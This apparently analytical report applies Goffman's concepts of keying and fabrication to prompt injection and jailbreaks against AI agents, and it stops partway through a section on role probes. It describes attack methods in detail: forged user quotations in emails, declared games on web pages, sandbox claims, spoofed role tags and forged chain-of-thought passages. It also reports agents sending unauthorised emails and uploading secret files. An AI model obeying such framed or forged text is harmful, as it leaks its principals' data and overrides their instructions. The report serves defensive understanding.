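# Frame manipulation attacks on AI agents, analysed with Goffman's keyings and fabrications

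## Goffman's keyings and fabrications, and how an AI agent reads its situation

In a frame manipulation attack, an attacker tries to make an AI agent do harm by giving it a false account of its situation. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The model's next action depends on who seems to be speaking to it, whether the situation looks real or pretended, and whose task it seems to be doing. An attacker who can change any of these impressions does not need to break into the software. It may be enough to put a few lines on a web page that look like a message from the agent's owner, or to tell the agent a story in which the harmful act is only a move in a game.

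In *Frame Analysis* (1974), the Canadian-American sociologist Erving Goffman (1922–82) developed a detailed vocabulary for how people read their situations. He distinguished keyings, which are pretences that everyone present knows about, from fabrications, which are deceptions that some of those present impose on the others. Researchers who study attacks on AI agents have built their own terms, mostly without drawing on his work. Where his concepts fit their cases, the fit is usually an interpretation that the researchers did not propose themselves.

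### The question and the frame

Goffman assumed that people in every situation ask themselves, "What is it that's going on here?" *The Pretence Awareness Contexts and Oscillating Nature of Coaching Frames* (Harrop, Gibbs and Carter, 2013), a study of how video-game players teach one another, quotes the passage in which he explains this. When people are confused, they ask the question openly. Most of the time they ask it tacitly, and the way they get on with things shows what answer they have assumed. If two men are hitting each other on a station platform, a traveller who calls the police has assumed that the fight is real, while one who smiles and walks on has assumed that it isn't.

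A frame is the understanding by which a participant interprets events and decides how to act. Goffman defined it more formally, in terms of the "principles of organization which govern events", at least social ones, and our involvement in them. Persson (2019), in *Framing Social Interaction*, traces the idea to the facts that people always share their situations with others and never have fully reliable knowledge about those others. They have to work out what is happening from incomplete evidence, usually quickly, and mostly by applying what they know from similar occasions.

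People can still be wrong about the situation they are in. Brooks, in *Understanding Virtuality*, stresses a passage in which Goffman places frames both in the mind and in the activity itself, as something that cognition "arrives at" rather than creates. Goffman was also sceptical of the Thomas theorem, a well-known sociological maxim which holds that if people define situations as real, the situations are real in their consequences. He called it "true as it reads but false as it is taken", a verdict Persson discusses at some length. A traveller who mistakes a beating for horseplay will walk on, which has real consequences, but the victim is still being beaten. Deception works because the deceived person acts in the real world on a reading that does not match it.

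Goffman's analysis starts with primary frameworks, the basic schemes people use to make sense of an event that is not a version of anything else. Natural frameworks cover events that nobody steers, such as a man slipping on ice. Social frameworks cover what somebody does on purpose, within rules, habits and institutions. A dispute can be entirely about which kind applies. Davis, in a 1975 *Review Symposium* on Goffman's book, gives the example of a man's death that the police attribute to a heart attack and the detective thinks was murder. When two angry men fight on a platform, a social primary framework covers the event completely, and people say that the fight is "really" happening.

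### Keying: everyone knows

Two brothers on the same platform might shove, grab and swing at each other while grinning and pulling their punches. Their movements come from fighting, but neither would say he is in a fight. Goffman calls this keying, by analogy with transposing music from one key to another. On pages 43 and 44 of his book, he defines a key as a set of conventions that turns an already meaningful activity into something modelled on it but "seen by the participants to be something quite else". Keying means applying those conventions.

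Persson's examples of keying include make-believe, contests and ceremonies, and practice is another. Harrop and colleagues watched players turn a match in a shooting game into a practice round for beginners, and on other occasions into a childish game of hide and seek, with the same software and much the same button presses. Such small physical changes are typical of keying. Goffman remarked, in a passage that Brooks quotes, that a keying may change the activity only slightly while it "utterly changes" what a participant would say was going on. An observer who recorded only the physical movements would therefore miss most of the difference. The brothers' scuffle is a keying because both of them know about the change.

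Goffman took this idea from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. Bateson's 1955 paper on play and fantasy, reprinted in his *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), describes two young monkeys at a San Francisco zoo whose play looked like combat. They could only keep playing if they exchanged signals that meant "this is play". The playful nip stands for the bite but doesn't mean what a bite would mean. This arrangement is fragile. In the Andaman Islands, for example, each side in a peace-making ceremony may strike the other, but people can mistake the ritual blows for real ones, and the ceremony then turns into a battle.

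### Fabrication: somebody does not know

A third pair of men on the platform have also practised their fight and pull their punches, but they shout as though they meant it. While a traveller stares at them, their partner walks off with her suitcase. Goffman calls this a fabrication, which he defined on page 83 as an "intentional effort of one or more individuals to manage activity" so that one or more others hold "a false belief about what it is that is going on". The people who run the fabrication are the operatives. The traveller, who does not know she is inside it, is the contained party.

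The blows in the staged fight may be identical to those of the two brothers. Persson locates the difference in what the people involved know: everyone in a keying is aware of the transformation, while at least one person in a fabrication is not. The test therefore has to be applied to each person separately. The two performers know they are play-fighting, but the traveller is deceived. If they put on the same fight in a theatre, for people who had bought tickets, it would be a keying again.

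A falsehood makes a fabrication only if it concerns the nature of the activity. Harrop and colleagues point out that Goffman did not count a bluff in poker as a fabrication, because bluffing is part of the game. The player who falls for it has a false belief about the cards, but he knows he is playing poker with people who will mislead him if they can. The same is true of a feint in a boxing match.

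Goffman sorted fabrications by whose interests they serve. Benign fabrications serve the contained party's interests or do it no great harm. They include practical jokes and, in Davis's list, psychology experiments. Exploitative fabrications serve the private interests of the operatives, as in espionage or a confidence trick. The distinction depends on purposes that the contained party usually cannot see. Until someone reveals it, a surprise party may involve the same evasions and locked doors as a fraud, which makes harmful fabrications hard to identify from the inside.

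### Layers and brackets

Transformations can be stacked, and Goffman called each one a lamination, or layer. In the staged fight, the performers have keyed a real fight into a mock one, then added a second layer, a fabrication that presents the mock fight as real. The traveller sees what looks like a single layer. The order can also be reversed. One brother might propose a play fight to get at the other's wallet, using the announcement "we are only playing" as cover. This is a fabricated keying, a pretence that someone declares in order to hide what he wants. It is harder to object to than a plain lie because the victim has accepted the game and thinks he knows exactly how much of it is pretend.

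Layered frames are less stable than simple ones, and Davis summarises how they fail. Keyings fail through ambiguity, dispute or error, as when a passer-by mistakes the filming of a bank robbery for a real one. Fabrications fail when the deceived find out. Davis reasoned that fabrications are more likely to fail than keyings because they depend on some people knowing more than others, and that they discredit the people who kept them up. The risk of being discredited is probably a weaker deterrent when the victim is software. A swindler caught by a traveller cannot easily use the same trick on her again, but an attacker can often reword a failed message slightly and try it on a fresh copy of an agent that has no memory of the earlier attempt.

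According to Goffman, people know when a frame begins and ends because conventional markers, which he called brackets, set an activity off from the events around it. Deterding (2009), in *The Game Frame*, describes them as cues that mark the beginning and end of a situation in space and time. The curtain in a theatre and the bell at a boxing match are examples. Goffman distinguished external brackets, which limit an activity from outside, from internal brackets, which mark short pauses within it. Between rounds, for instance, a boxer may sit down and drink water without giving up the match.

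People rely heavily on brackets, even though they are easy to ignore or fake. The bell ends a round only because the boxers and the crowd accept that it does. It can't stop anyone from throwing another punch, and anybody with a bell could ring it. The platform thieves gain their advantage by leaving out the opening bracket, so the traveller doesn't know she is watching a show. Other deceivers add a bracket where it does not belong.

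### Two meanings of "framing"

The word "frame" has a second, more common meaning, which causes confusion because AI security uses it too. In media studies, to frame an event is to emphasise some aspects of it over others. Psychologists use the word for differences in wording that change the emphasis but not the facts, and their standard example is a medical treatment described as having "90% survival" or "10% mortality". One newspaper may call the fight on the platform a brawl and another may call it self-defence, but both agree that two men fought, whereas a frame in Goffman's sense determines whether there was a fight at all.

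*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), a paper on detecting disguised harmful requests, uses "framing" in the psychological sense. It treats each prompt as a combination of a goal, which is what the writer wants, and a framing, which is how they present it. In its account, the framing sets the weight of each consideration for and against answering, and the model complies when the weighted total passes a learned threshold. An attacker can therefore turn a refusal into an answer by changing only the framing.

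The two meanings overlap. Putting a request inside a short story changes both its wording and the kind of activity that appears to be under way. But the remedies would differ. To resist a trick of emphasis, a model would have to look past the presentation to the goal. To resist a false frame, it would have to find out whether the situation is as the text describes it, and examining the goal more closely may not settle that. For example, whether a request to delete some files is acceptable can depend on whether the person asking owns them.

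### What an agent has in front of it

Goffman mostly wrote about people in one another's presence, though Deterding notes that he did not limit framing to such situations, and others have since applied his concepts to online games and virtual workplaces. Applying them to a language model is a further step, since it is an open question whether such a model holds beliefs. The analysis here only assumes that the model's next action depends on how its input describes the situation, and that an inaccurate description can lead it to act against the people it works for.

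That input is a single stream of text called the context. Suppose a travel company runs an agent, and a customer asks it to book a hotel in Lisbon. The context opens with a system prompt, in which the company explains what the agent is for and what it may do, followed by the customer's message. The model then writes some reasoning and a command to search for hotels. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the end of the context. The model reads the whole context again, including its own earlier reasoning, and produces the next step. By the time it books a room, the context may hold dozens of pages, including a hotel's description of itself and reviews by people whom neither the company nor the customer has met.

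Software separates the parts with role tags, which are markers in the context that label a stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. Users normally cannot see them. Developers train their models to treat text differently depending on its tag. The nearest equivalent in Goffman's scheme is the bracket, and role tags share its weakness. A tag records the channel through which text arrived, which is not the same as its provenance, or original source. If the customer pastes in a stranger's email, the user tag covers the stranger's words too. Careful software stops outsiders from inserting genuine tags, but it cannot stop them from writing text that resembles one.

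Developers also rank the channels. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic survey of prompt injection, condense the documents of several AI companies into tiers of authority:

| Authority | What reaches the model this way |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The developer's hard rules and the model's safety training |
| Full | The system prompt of the platform or provider |
| High | Instructions from the operator, the business that builds an application on the model; most descriptions of tools |
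| Medium | The user's messages and settings |
| Low or none | The model's own earlier turns and working notes |
| None | Tool results, web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files, automatically saved memories, messages from subordinate agents, text quoted inside a user's message |

The developer, the operator and the user are the agent's principals, the parties whose instructions it is meant to follow. By default, text from a lower channel does not override an instruction from a higher one, however authoritative the text sounds. Damianakis and Psounis draw this governing rule from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. The ranking of channels is a summary, not an industry standard. Companies disagree about how far a model should trust its own earlier turns, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools,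 treats the tools' descriptions as untrusted by default.

The bottom row covers nearly everything an agent encounters once it starts work, and the agent is supposed to treat all of it as information only. For example, the agent can learn from a hotel page that breakfast ends at ten, but it should not follow an instruction on that page to forward the customer's passport details.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

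Prompt injection occurs when that rule fails and an attacker's text overrides a principal's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text. In indirect injection, a third party puts the text in material that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output, and the user may be as unaware of the attack as the agent.

Damianakis and Psounis define the attack formally. They write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the collection of data segments. The model should obey s and u and treat d purely as data. The attacker composes a text x and places it in u for a direct injection, or in one of the segments of d for an indirect one. The model produces a response R, and a fixed judge decides whether R achieves the attacker's objective O in violation of the rules in force. The attacker tries to find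 the x that maximises the probability of a positive verdict. The verdict can vary because a model can respond differently to the same text. Experimenters estimate this probability with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. It is defined by its target, the model's own training, whereas an injection is defined by its method, overriding somebody's instructions, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Damianakis and Psounis give examples that are only one or the other. An attacker who makes a company's support bot recommend a competitor has carried out an injection without breaking any safety rule. In the "grandma" exploit, a user asks the model to play a fond grandmother whose reminiscences contain forbidden material. This is a jailbreak,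 and when the model has no system prompt, it overrides no instructions. Many attacks are both. An email that gets an agent to write malicious code for a stranger overrides the user's task and defeats the safety training.

Neither definition mentions frames, but the survey comes close to them. It describes a model's handling of injected text as six decisions, each about one part of the text: the instruction itself, its apparent source, whether an inspector could read it, the reason it offers for complying, the situation it describes, and the form of response it asks for. An attack changes at least one of these parts while keeping the underlying request the same. The apparent source and the situation, which the survey glosses as "world or role", bear directly on Goffman's question because they concern who is speaking and whether this is a game. *Invitations to Search* (2026), a study of coding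 agents, similarly suggests that agents appear to judge an action by how well it fits the task as they understand it, rather than against an abstract set of rules. The study offers this as a description and does not test the mechanism.

These attacks now occur outside the laboratory. The survey cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an outsider extract data without the victim clicking on anything, and a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 containing injections. That is about one in 100,000, so most pages an agent opens are harmless. But attackers choose where to put the text, and an agent that reads its owner's email will open any message they send there.

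### Reading a situation from text alone

The traveller on the platform can check what is happening in ways that the agent cannot. Goffman distinguished the expressions people give, chiefly what they say, from those they give off, which observers gather from a tone of voice, a glance or a hesitation. People have less control over the expressions they give off, which is why someone who suspects a lie watches the speaker's face. The traveller might notice that neither man is ever out of breath. She can also ask a bystander or turn round to check on her suitcase. She may still be fooled because, as Goffman put it in a passage that Persson quotes, the reality that concerns her is out of sight for the moment and "appearances must be relied upon in its stead".

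An agent has a narrower range of appearances to rely on. Apart from what training has left in the model, almost everything it can learn about where it is, whom it is serving and whether the situation is real arrives as text in its context. The company wrote some of that text, the customer wrote some, and the rest came from whoever had access to the pages, files and inboxes the agent opened. An author's style or errors can give away a little, but the author can revise them before sending the text. If the agent checks a claim with a tool, the result is more text in the same context, and its value as evidence depends on whether the attacker could have written that too.

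## Which attacks on agents are shared pretences and which are deceptions

An attacker who writes part of an agent's context can lie to the agent about its situation. But an agent can also do harm when nobody has lied to it. The same words can also be an honest proposal or a trick, depending on who writes them. Three questions adapted from Goffman's definitions help sort these cases.

Whether an attack is a shared pretence or a deception depends first on what each party thinks is happening. Goffman's test applies to each person separately, so the analysis has to cover the agent, its user, the operator and whoever wrote the text. A story is a keying only if all of them know it is a story.

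It also matters who declared the situation and whether they had the authority to do so. A spectator who shouts "stop" can't end a boxing match the way a referee can. For an agent, the ranking of channels is a rough guide to who has this authority. A user may propose a game as part of her own task, but the author of a web page has no right to start one with the agent.

The last question is whether actions within the pretence have real effects. When a character in a short story sends an email, no real email is sent, but an agent with an email tool can send one while telling the same story.

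### One request in four settings

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant whose system prompt forbids it to send internal documents outside the firm. The assistant can read mail, open web pages and send messages. On four occasions it sends the notes of a confidential meeting to an outsider. Damianakis and Psounis use much the same task to illustrate the techniques in their survey. They do not use Goffman's terms, so the classification here is this report's.

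| Case | What happens | Who misreads the activity | Who declared it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open story | The user proposes a story in which an assistant sends the notes | Possibly nobody | The user, who may propose stories but cannot lift the company's ban | Keying with real effects |
| False purpose | The user says that an auditor needs the notes | The agent and the company | The user, who may set tasks but is lying about this one | Fabrication |
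| Forged message | A received email poses as the user | The agent, the user and the company | An outsider with no authority | Fabrication |
| Declared game | A web page announces a game that the agent wins by sending the notes | The user and the company, and the agent if it takes the game for nothing more | The author of the page, who has no authority | Fabricated keying |

In the open story, the user says outright that the scene is fiction, and the assistant treats it as fiction. While writing the scene, the assistant calls the real email tool, and the message reaches a real mailbox. Neither is mistaken about the activity, so even a perfect detector of deception would find nothing. A rule that bars this user from sending these notes to that address, in a story or outside one, could still prevent the harm.

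The case is this clear only if the user is candid. Someone who wants the notes disclosed, and expects the assistant to refuse a plain request, might propose the same story in the same words. The story would then be a fabricated keying, because it would hide the user's aim. The assistant could also mistake the email tool for a prop without anyone intending to deceive it. According to Davis, this kind of error is one way keyings fail.

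Harm without deception has also occurred in experiments. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) built 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked an assistant to do an internal task that its principal had authorised and to send an outside contact a message the principal had not approved. The emails contained no false claims of authority. GPT-5.2 still sent the outside message 65% of the time, GPT-5.4 34%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 6%. When the principal added that outside messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the experiment shows that an agent can overstep its authority while reading its situation correctly.

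The false purpose is a plain fabrication by someone entitled to give orders. The user's message arrives through the right channel, and checking its provenance would only confirm that she wrote it. She lies about the activity itself, so the assistant mistakes a leak for an audit. A lie about the date of the meeting would be closer to the poker bluff, because the assistant would still know what it was doing. The false purpose works only if the assistant treats audits as an exception to the company's ban. If it applied the ban regardless of purpose, it would not need to find out whether the auditor existed.

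The forged message deceives both the user, who thinks her assistant is summarising her mail, and the assistant, which treats its actions as what she wants. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this kind of attack on an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user's prompt authorised only reading, and a second copy of the model wrote emails meant to get the assistant to send something anyway. The attacking copy used details of each failure to revise its next attempt, for up to 15 rounds in each of three separate runs.

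The attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. The most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. The change of frame is visible in the assistant's written reasoning, where it flagged the unrefined email as an injection but described the invented quotation as something the user had "explicitly stated". When the researchers reused the best emails unchanged against other models, the success rate was 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% for GPT-5.2 and 63.3% for GPT-5.4. An attack counted as successful if the assistant sent any email at all, so these rates do not show how often a forged quotation would make the assistant leak confidential notes.

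The declared game differs from the forged message because part of what the attacker says is true. The page does announce a game, and the assistant is right to read it as one. But the announcement hides the fact that the attacker actually wants the notes. The user doesn't know that a game is under way.

Whether the language of puzzles and contests is an attack can depend entirely on who introduced it. *Invitations to Search* describes two ways this language reaches coding agents. Developers of hackathons and coding challenges use it to motivate people, and an attacker can plant it in a file that the agent reads. The same sentence is a keying when it comes from a principal and a fabrication when it comes from a stranger. We can classify the web page without knowing its author's motives, because even an author who sincerely thought the game harmless would have no right to enrol somebody else's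 assistant in it.

### Can a model tell a shared story from a fabrication?

Sprocket Security, a firm that companies hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, applied Goffman directly to language models in a series of essays in 2026. *The Frame Problem, part 1* compares a punch in a boxing ring with the same punch on the street, and argues that prompts work similarly. A model that refuses a bare request for database attack code may supply it if the prompt presents it as material for a security course. The firm says people choose between frames strategically, whereas a model shifts between them statistically, as the wording makes some continuations more likely than others.

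Sprocket Security's *The Frame Problem, part 2* discusses the distinction between keyings and fabrications. It argues that a model cannot tell fiction that everyone recognises as fiction from a situation in which someone is deceived, because the model cannot independently check what it reads. It concludes that the model is "always potentially contained in a fabrication it cannot detect".

This is an argument, not an experimental result. The firm tried one prompt, which combined a claimed university post, a course exercise and some science fiction, on several unnamed models, and all of them wrote the requested phishing email. But the firm does not report how many attempts it made or compare results with the elements removed, so the trial does not show which elements mattered, if any. The firm also sells the security assessments that the essay recommends.

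Some of Sprocket Security's examples concern emphasis, not frames in Goffman's sense. The firm retells a study by Shapira and colleagues in which a stranger asked an agent for the social security number in its owner's email, and the agent refused. The stranger then asked for the full text of recent emails, and the agent sent everything, including the number. Sprocket Security calls this a different frame, but in its account the stranger invented no story, role or test for the second request and only stopped naming the sensitive item.

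Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a related argument and state its conditions. They divide what an agent observes into z, the evidence it has verified, and u, everything else. Suppose an email says that a department head has approved a travel refund. The approval could be real or invented by an attacker, but z and u are the same in both cases. The agent must then pay the refund with the same probability, p, in both cases. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p if the approval is fake, and blocks a legitimate refund with probability 1 − p if it is real. Reducing the probability of one error increases that of the other by the same amount.

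Whether such a pair of states exists depends on what the agent can verify, and the proof does not establish that one always does. If the agent can ask the department head or check a digital signature, the two states no longer look alike. So "always" in Sprocket Security's conclusion is too strong for an agent that can make independent checks, though it may well hold for a chatbot that has only the conversation.

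An agent does not always have to know whether a declaration is sincere. Sprocket Security draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some utterances perform an act instead of describing one, and that they misfire when the conditions for the act are missing. Declaring a game is such an utterance, so an agent could treat a web page's declaration as void because the page's author has no authority to make it.

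### How common each kind is

PIAtlas, a classification that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, gives the fullest count of how attackers build these texts. Its six classes match the six parts of an injected text that their survey distinguishes. They applied it to templates, which are attack texts with the specific request left blank. Of these, 4,663 came from 13 published benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a public competition whose entrants tried to manipulate a simulated email assistant protected by live defences. The percentages add up to more than 100 because most attacks combine classes.

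| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmark templates | Competition templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, by imitating role tags, earlier turns or tool results | 35.3% | 75.6% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | 5.4% | 68.7% |
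| Social engineering | The reason to comply, given in ordinary prose | 29.5% | 66.6% |
| Scenario framing | The situation, by declaring a role, simulation, story or game | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 8.4% | 11.8% |

These classes do not match the distinction between keying and fabrication, because Damianakis and Psounis wanted annotators to judge the text without guessing the writer's intentions. The open story and the declared game count as scenario framing, and the false purpose counts as social engineering. The forged message counts as social engineering if it only claims to come from the user, and as structural spoofing if it imitates the markings of a user's turn. Scenario framing also covers claims about the model's mode or environment, whether the writer presents them as make-believe or as fact.

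A claimed test is therefore classed as scenario framing if the attacker says the agent is running in a sandbox where nothing has consequences, but as social engineering if the attacker says the request is part of an authorised security test. Both would be fabricated keyings in Goffman's terms, so the figures for scenario framing undercount fabricated keyings.

Most attacks that use make-believe also give the agent a real-world reason to comply. Of the roughly 630 benchmark templates with scenario framing, 482 (about three quarters) also contain social engineering.

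Attackers who face working defences seem to turn to forgery, but there is little evidence that they give up stories and games. Spoofing rises from 35% in the benchmark set to 76% in the competition, and leaving out BrowseSafe, a benchmark for browser agents, only changes the first figure to about 36%. Scenario framing falls from about 14% to 4%, but this reflects the contents of BrowseSafe more than attackers' habits. BrowseSafe supplied 1,079 of the benchmark templates, and 51% of those use scenario framing. These roughly 550 templates make up nearly nine in ten of all the scenario-framed templates in the benchmark set. In the rest of the set, the share is only about 2%, which is lower than in the competition.

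The competition is limited evidence because it was a single event with one kind of target, and a forged header may suit an email better than a game does. The 4,000 templates were sampled at random from a pool that over-represents submissions that got the assistant to call its email tool. The percentages also reflect what entrants tried rather than what worked, since only 1.4% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective.

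Labelling errors matter less. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels, and one researcher, the only human annotator, independently labelled 300 templates as a check. Correcting for their disagreements leaves scenario framing at 13.1% and 5.3% in the two sets, with a gap of 7.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 10.5).

Researchers commonly evaluate defences for agents on AgentDojo, InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDyn, none of which contains scenario-framed templates. A defence can therefore score very well on all four without being tested against an attack that openly declares a game.

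Such attacks also occur outside benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis analysed 13 publicly disclosed incidents and found scenario framing in two. In a 2024 attack on Claude's computer-use feature, the attackers used a PDF to tell the agent that it was in a security-testing sandbox and to give it a destructive command. In 2026, attackers told coding agents that they were in a safe environment. Thirteen incidents are too few to estimate how common such framing is, but in both cases the attackers used a pretence that an agent might plausibly meet in its ordinary work, rather than a story or a game.

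### The objection that a model has no beliefs

Goffman defined a fabrication by the false belief it produces, so applying the term to attacks on language models raises the question of whether the models have beliefs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs in the relevant sense. If they have none, one objection goes, nobody can deceive them, and words like "contained party" are only metaphors. One way forward the paper describes is to weaken the definition of deception, and the other is to look inside models for states that work like beliefs.

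*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) takes the first approach. It defines deception as occurring when a receiver "registers (or believes)" something from a sender who stands to benefit, and acts as if it meant something untrue. The study uses this definition to judge models as deceivers, but it applies equally well when a model is the victim. In the forged message, the assistant registers the invented quotation and acts as if the user had asked for the notes to be sent, which she had not, and the attacker benefits. The definition does not depend on what, if anything, the assistant experiences.

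There is also some evidence that talk of belief helps predict what models do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three settings. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a given player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was the werewolf, or which condition of a social-science experiment would produce the higher result. They were asked 16 differently worded questions about each case, some requiring a probability and others a decision or a bet.

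Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j they assumed that

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

where aⱼ = 1 means that the model chose to act, logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), and αⱼ and βⱼ are constants estimated for that question. With a positive βⱼ, a stronger belief makes the action more likely. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent.

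Smolin and Wilder leave open whether z is a belief. Their settings concern facts about patients, players and experiments. They did not test how a model interprets its own situation, such as who is giving it instructions or whether its actions are real.

Beliefs about situations may be harder to determine. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model's beliefs change easily with its context, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. An assistant that joins the web page's game might have a false belief about what it is doing, or it might only be playing along. It would be difficult to tell which from its behaviour alone.

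This uncertainty matters less for sorting attacks than it seems to, because Goffman's test applies to each party separately. In the forged-message and declared-game cases, the user is a person with ordinary beliefs who is wrong about what her assistant is doing, so both are fabrications whatever is true of the model. The objection is stronger in the false-purpose case, where the user is the deceiver. Even there, any company staff who know about the notes believe the assistant is sending them to an auditor.

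### The objection that "instructions and data" is simpler

Most security researchers describe these attacks without mentioning frames. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) uses the term "instruction–data boundary failure" and reports a growing consensus that separating instructions from data is a central problem. On this view, an injection succeeds when the model confuses the two. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes the problem more broadly, as an inability to maintain a stable hierarchy of authority among sources that deserve different levels of trust. If these accounts are sufficient, Goffman's terms are unnecessary.

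Good evidence supports the simpler account, that injection works because models confuse the channels for instructions and data. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who cut the success rate of one type of injection from 96% to zero by mechanically separating the two channels. It also cites Chang and colleagues, who raised attack success from 5.18% to 32.05% by forging role tags inside tool output, as one would expect on this account. A study discussed in Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) also links injection to models' confusion about roles.

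*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) separates three things a model can do with an injected instruction: execute it, process it as data, or ignore it. An assistant summarising the web page should report that the page invites AI readers to play a game, but should not play it. An assistant that silently drops the passage is just as safe but gives the user an incomplete summary, and the attack success rate alone would not distinguish the two.

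The simpler vocabulary is mostly enough to describe the forged message and the declared game, since both depend on text from a channel that the assistant should not take instructions from. It does not describe the open story or the false purpose, where the text is an instruction from the user and the assistant is right to read it as one. The problem in those cases is that the story has real effects or that the stated purpose is a lie.

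It also struggles with statements that bear on what an agent should do without ordering anything, such as the department head's approval of a refund. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an agent which disregards all such statements will ignore genuine approvals along with false ones. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an email containing the phrase "email the CEO". The phrase is harmless when a user wants the email summarised, but it is an attack when somebody planted it to extract data. According to the paper, existing definitions cannot distinguish these cases. That criticism applies better to filters that look for suspicious wording than to the definitions, since Damianakis and Psounis count an injection as successful only if the response breaks the rules in force.

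In a further test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian isolated the false claim by writing 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one email the clause falsely stated that the assistant already had permission to reply, and in the other it made an ordinary remark, for instance that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, could barely tell the emails apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is not very surprising, since neither email in a pair contained the override phrases that such detectors learn to recognise.

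When the user had authorised only reading, an assistant built on Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and to 49.8% of those without it. The deception added about four percentage points to an error the assistant already made about half the time.

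## Text that passes for the user, the system or the agent's own reasoning

An attacker's simplest fabrication is to lie to an agent about who is speaking, which needs no story, game or test. An agent should take no orders from a web page, so an attacker who controls the page gains most by making its text pass for something with more authority. The text might pass for a message from the user, an instruction from the system prompt, or a conclusion the agent has already reached in its own reasoning.

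Models can mistake text on a web page for the words of the user, the system or their own reasoning, even though an attacker who can only write on the page cannot remove the role tag that marks it as tool output. The tag is enough to identify the speaker, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for why models so often fail to go by it.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model could resist a command hidden in a web page. It could recognise that the command comes from a page and so carries no authority, however the attacker words it. Or it could have memorised from training that some requests, such as those to upload password files, are usually malicious. The two look the same from the outside until somebody invents a new attack, because a model that relies on memory would resist only what resembles its training examples.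 They argue that current models mostly rely on memory, and they call the underlying failure role confusion, in which text that imitates a role acquires that role's authority.

### Forged reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers give this text its own role tag, and models learn to act on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues tested whether models would also act on an outsider's imitation of their reasoning. For each harmful request, a second model wrote a short passage in the style of the target model's reasoning, concluding that the request was acceptable. The researchers attached the passage to the request and sent both in one message, without revising failed attempts.

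The first test of forged reasoning used ordinary chat and the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the bare requests. With forged reasoning attached, the two open-weight gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and three versions of GPT-5 complied between 17% and 52% of the time. The method succeeded 74% to 92% of the time on models from three other developers.

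In the agent experiment, the forgery appeared in a tool result. An agent with command-line access had to summarise a Wikipedia page while its workspace held a file of secrets. Hidden text in the page contained a command to upload the file. Over 100 pages, the command alone worked 0–2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. When the hidden text also included forged reasoning, the rates rose to 56–70%. In one run that Ye and colleagues reproduce in full, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent first noted that it was not allowed to upload secrets, then adopted the forged conclusion and uploaded them.

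Two variations on the chat attack help explain why it works. In one, the forged passages gave absurd reasons for complying, such as the colour of the user's shirt or possession of a lucky coin. These succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible reasons. In the other, a model reworded each passage in ordinary prose but kept the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

The argument's style therefore mattered far more than its quality, which made almost no difference. This suggests that the models did not evaluate the argument at all, but it does not prove that they mistook it for their own. A passage in the right style might influence what a model writes next even if the model does not mistake its source. Ye and colleagues examined the models' internals to test whether they made this mistake.

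### How a role probe works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that reflects the token and the text before it. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict some property from these numbers.

A probe trained on real conversations to detect roles could score well by recognising style and ignoring the tags, because in those conversations the style matches the tag. Text with a user tag tends to look like a question, and text with a reasoning tag sounds like reasoning.

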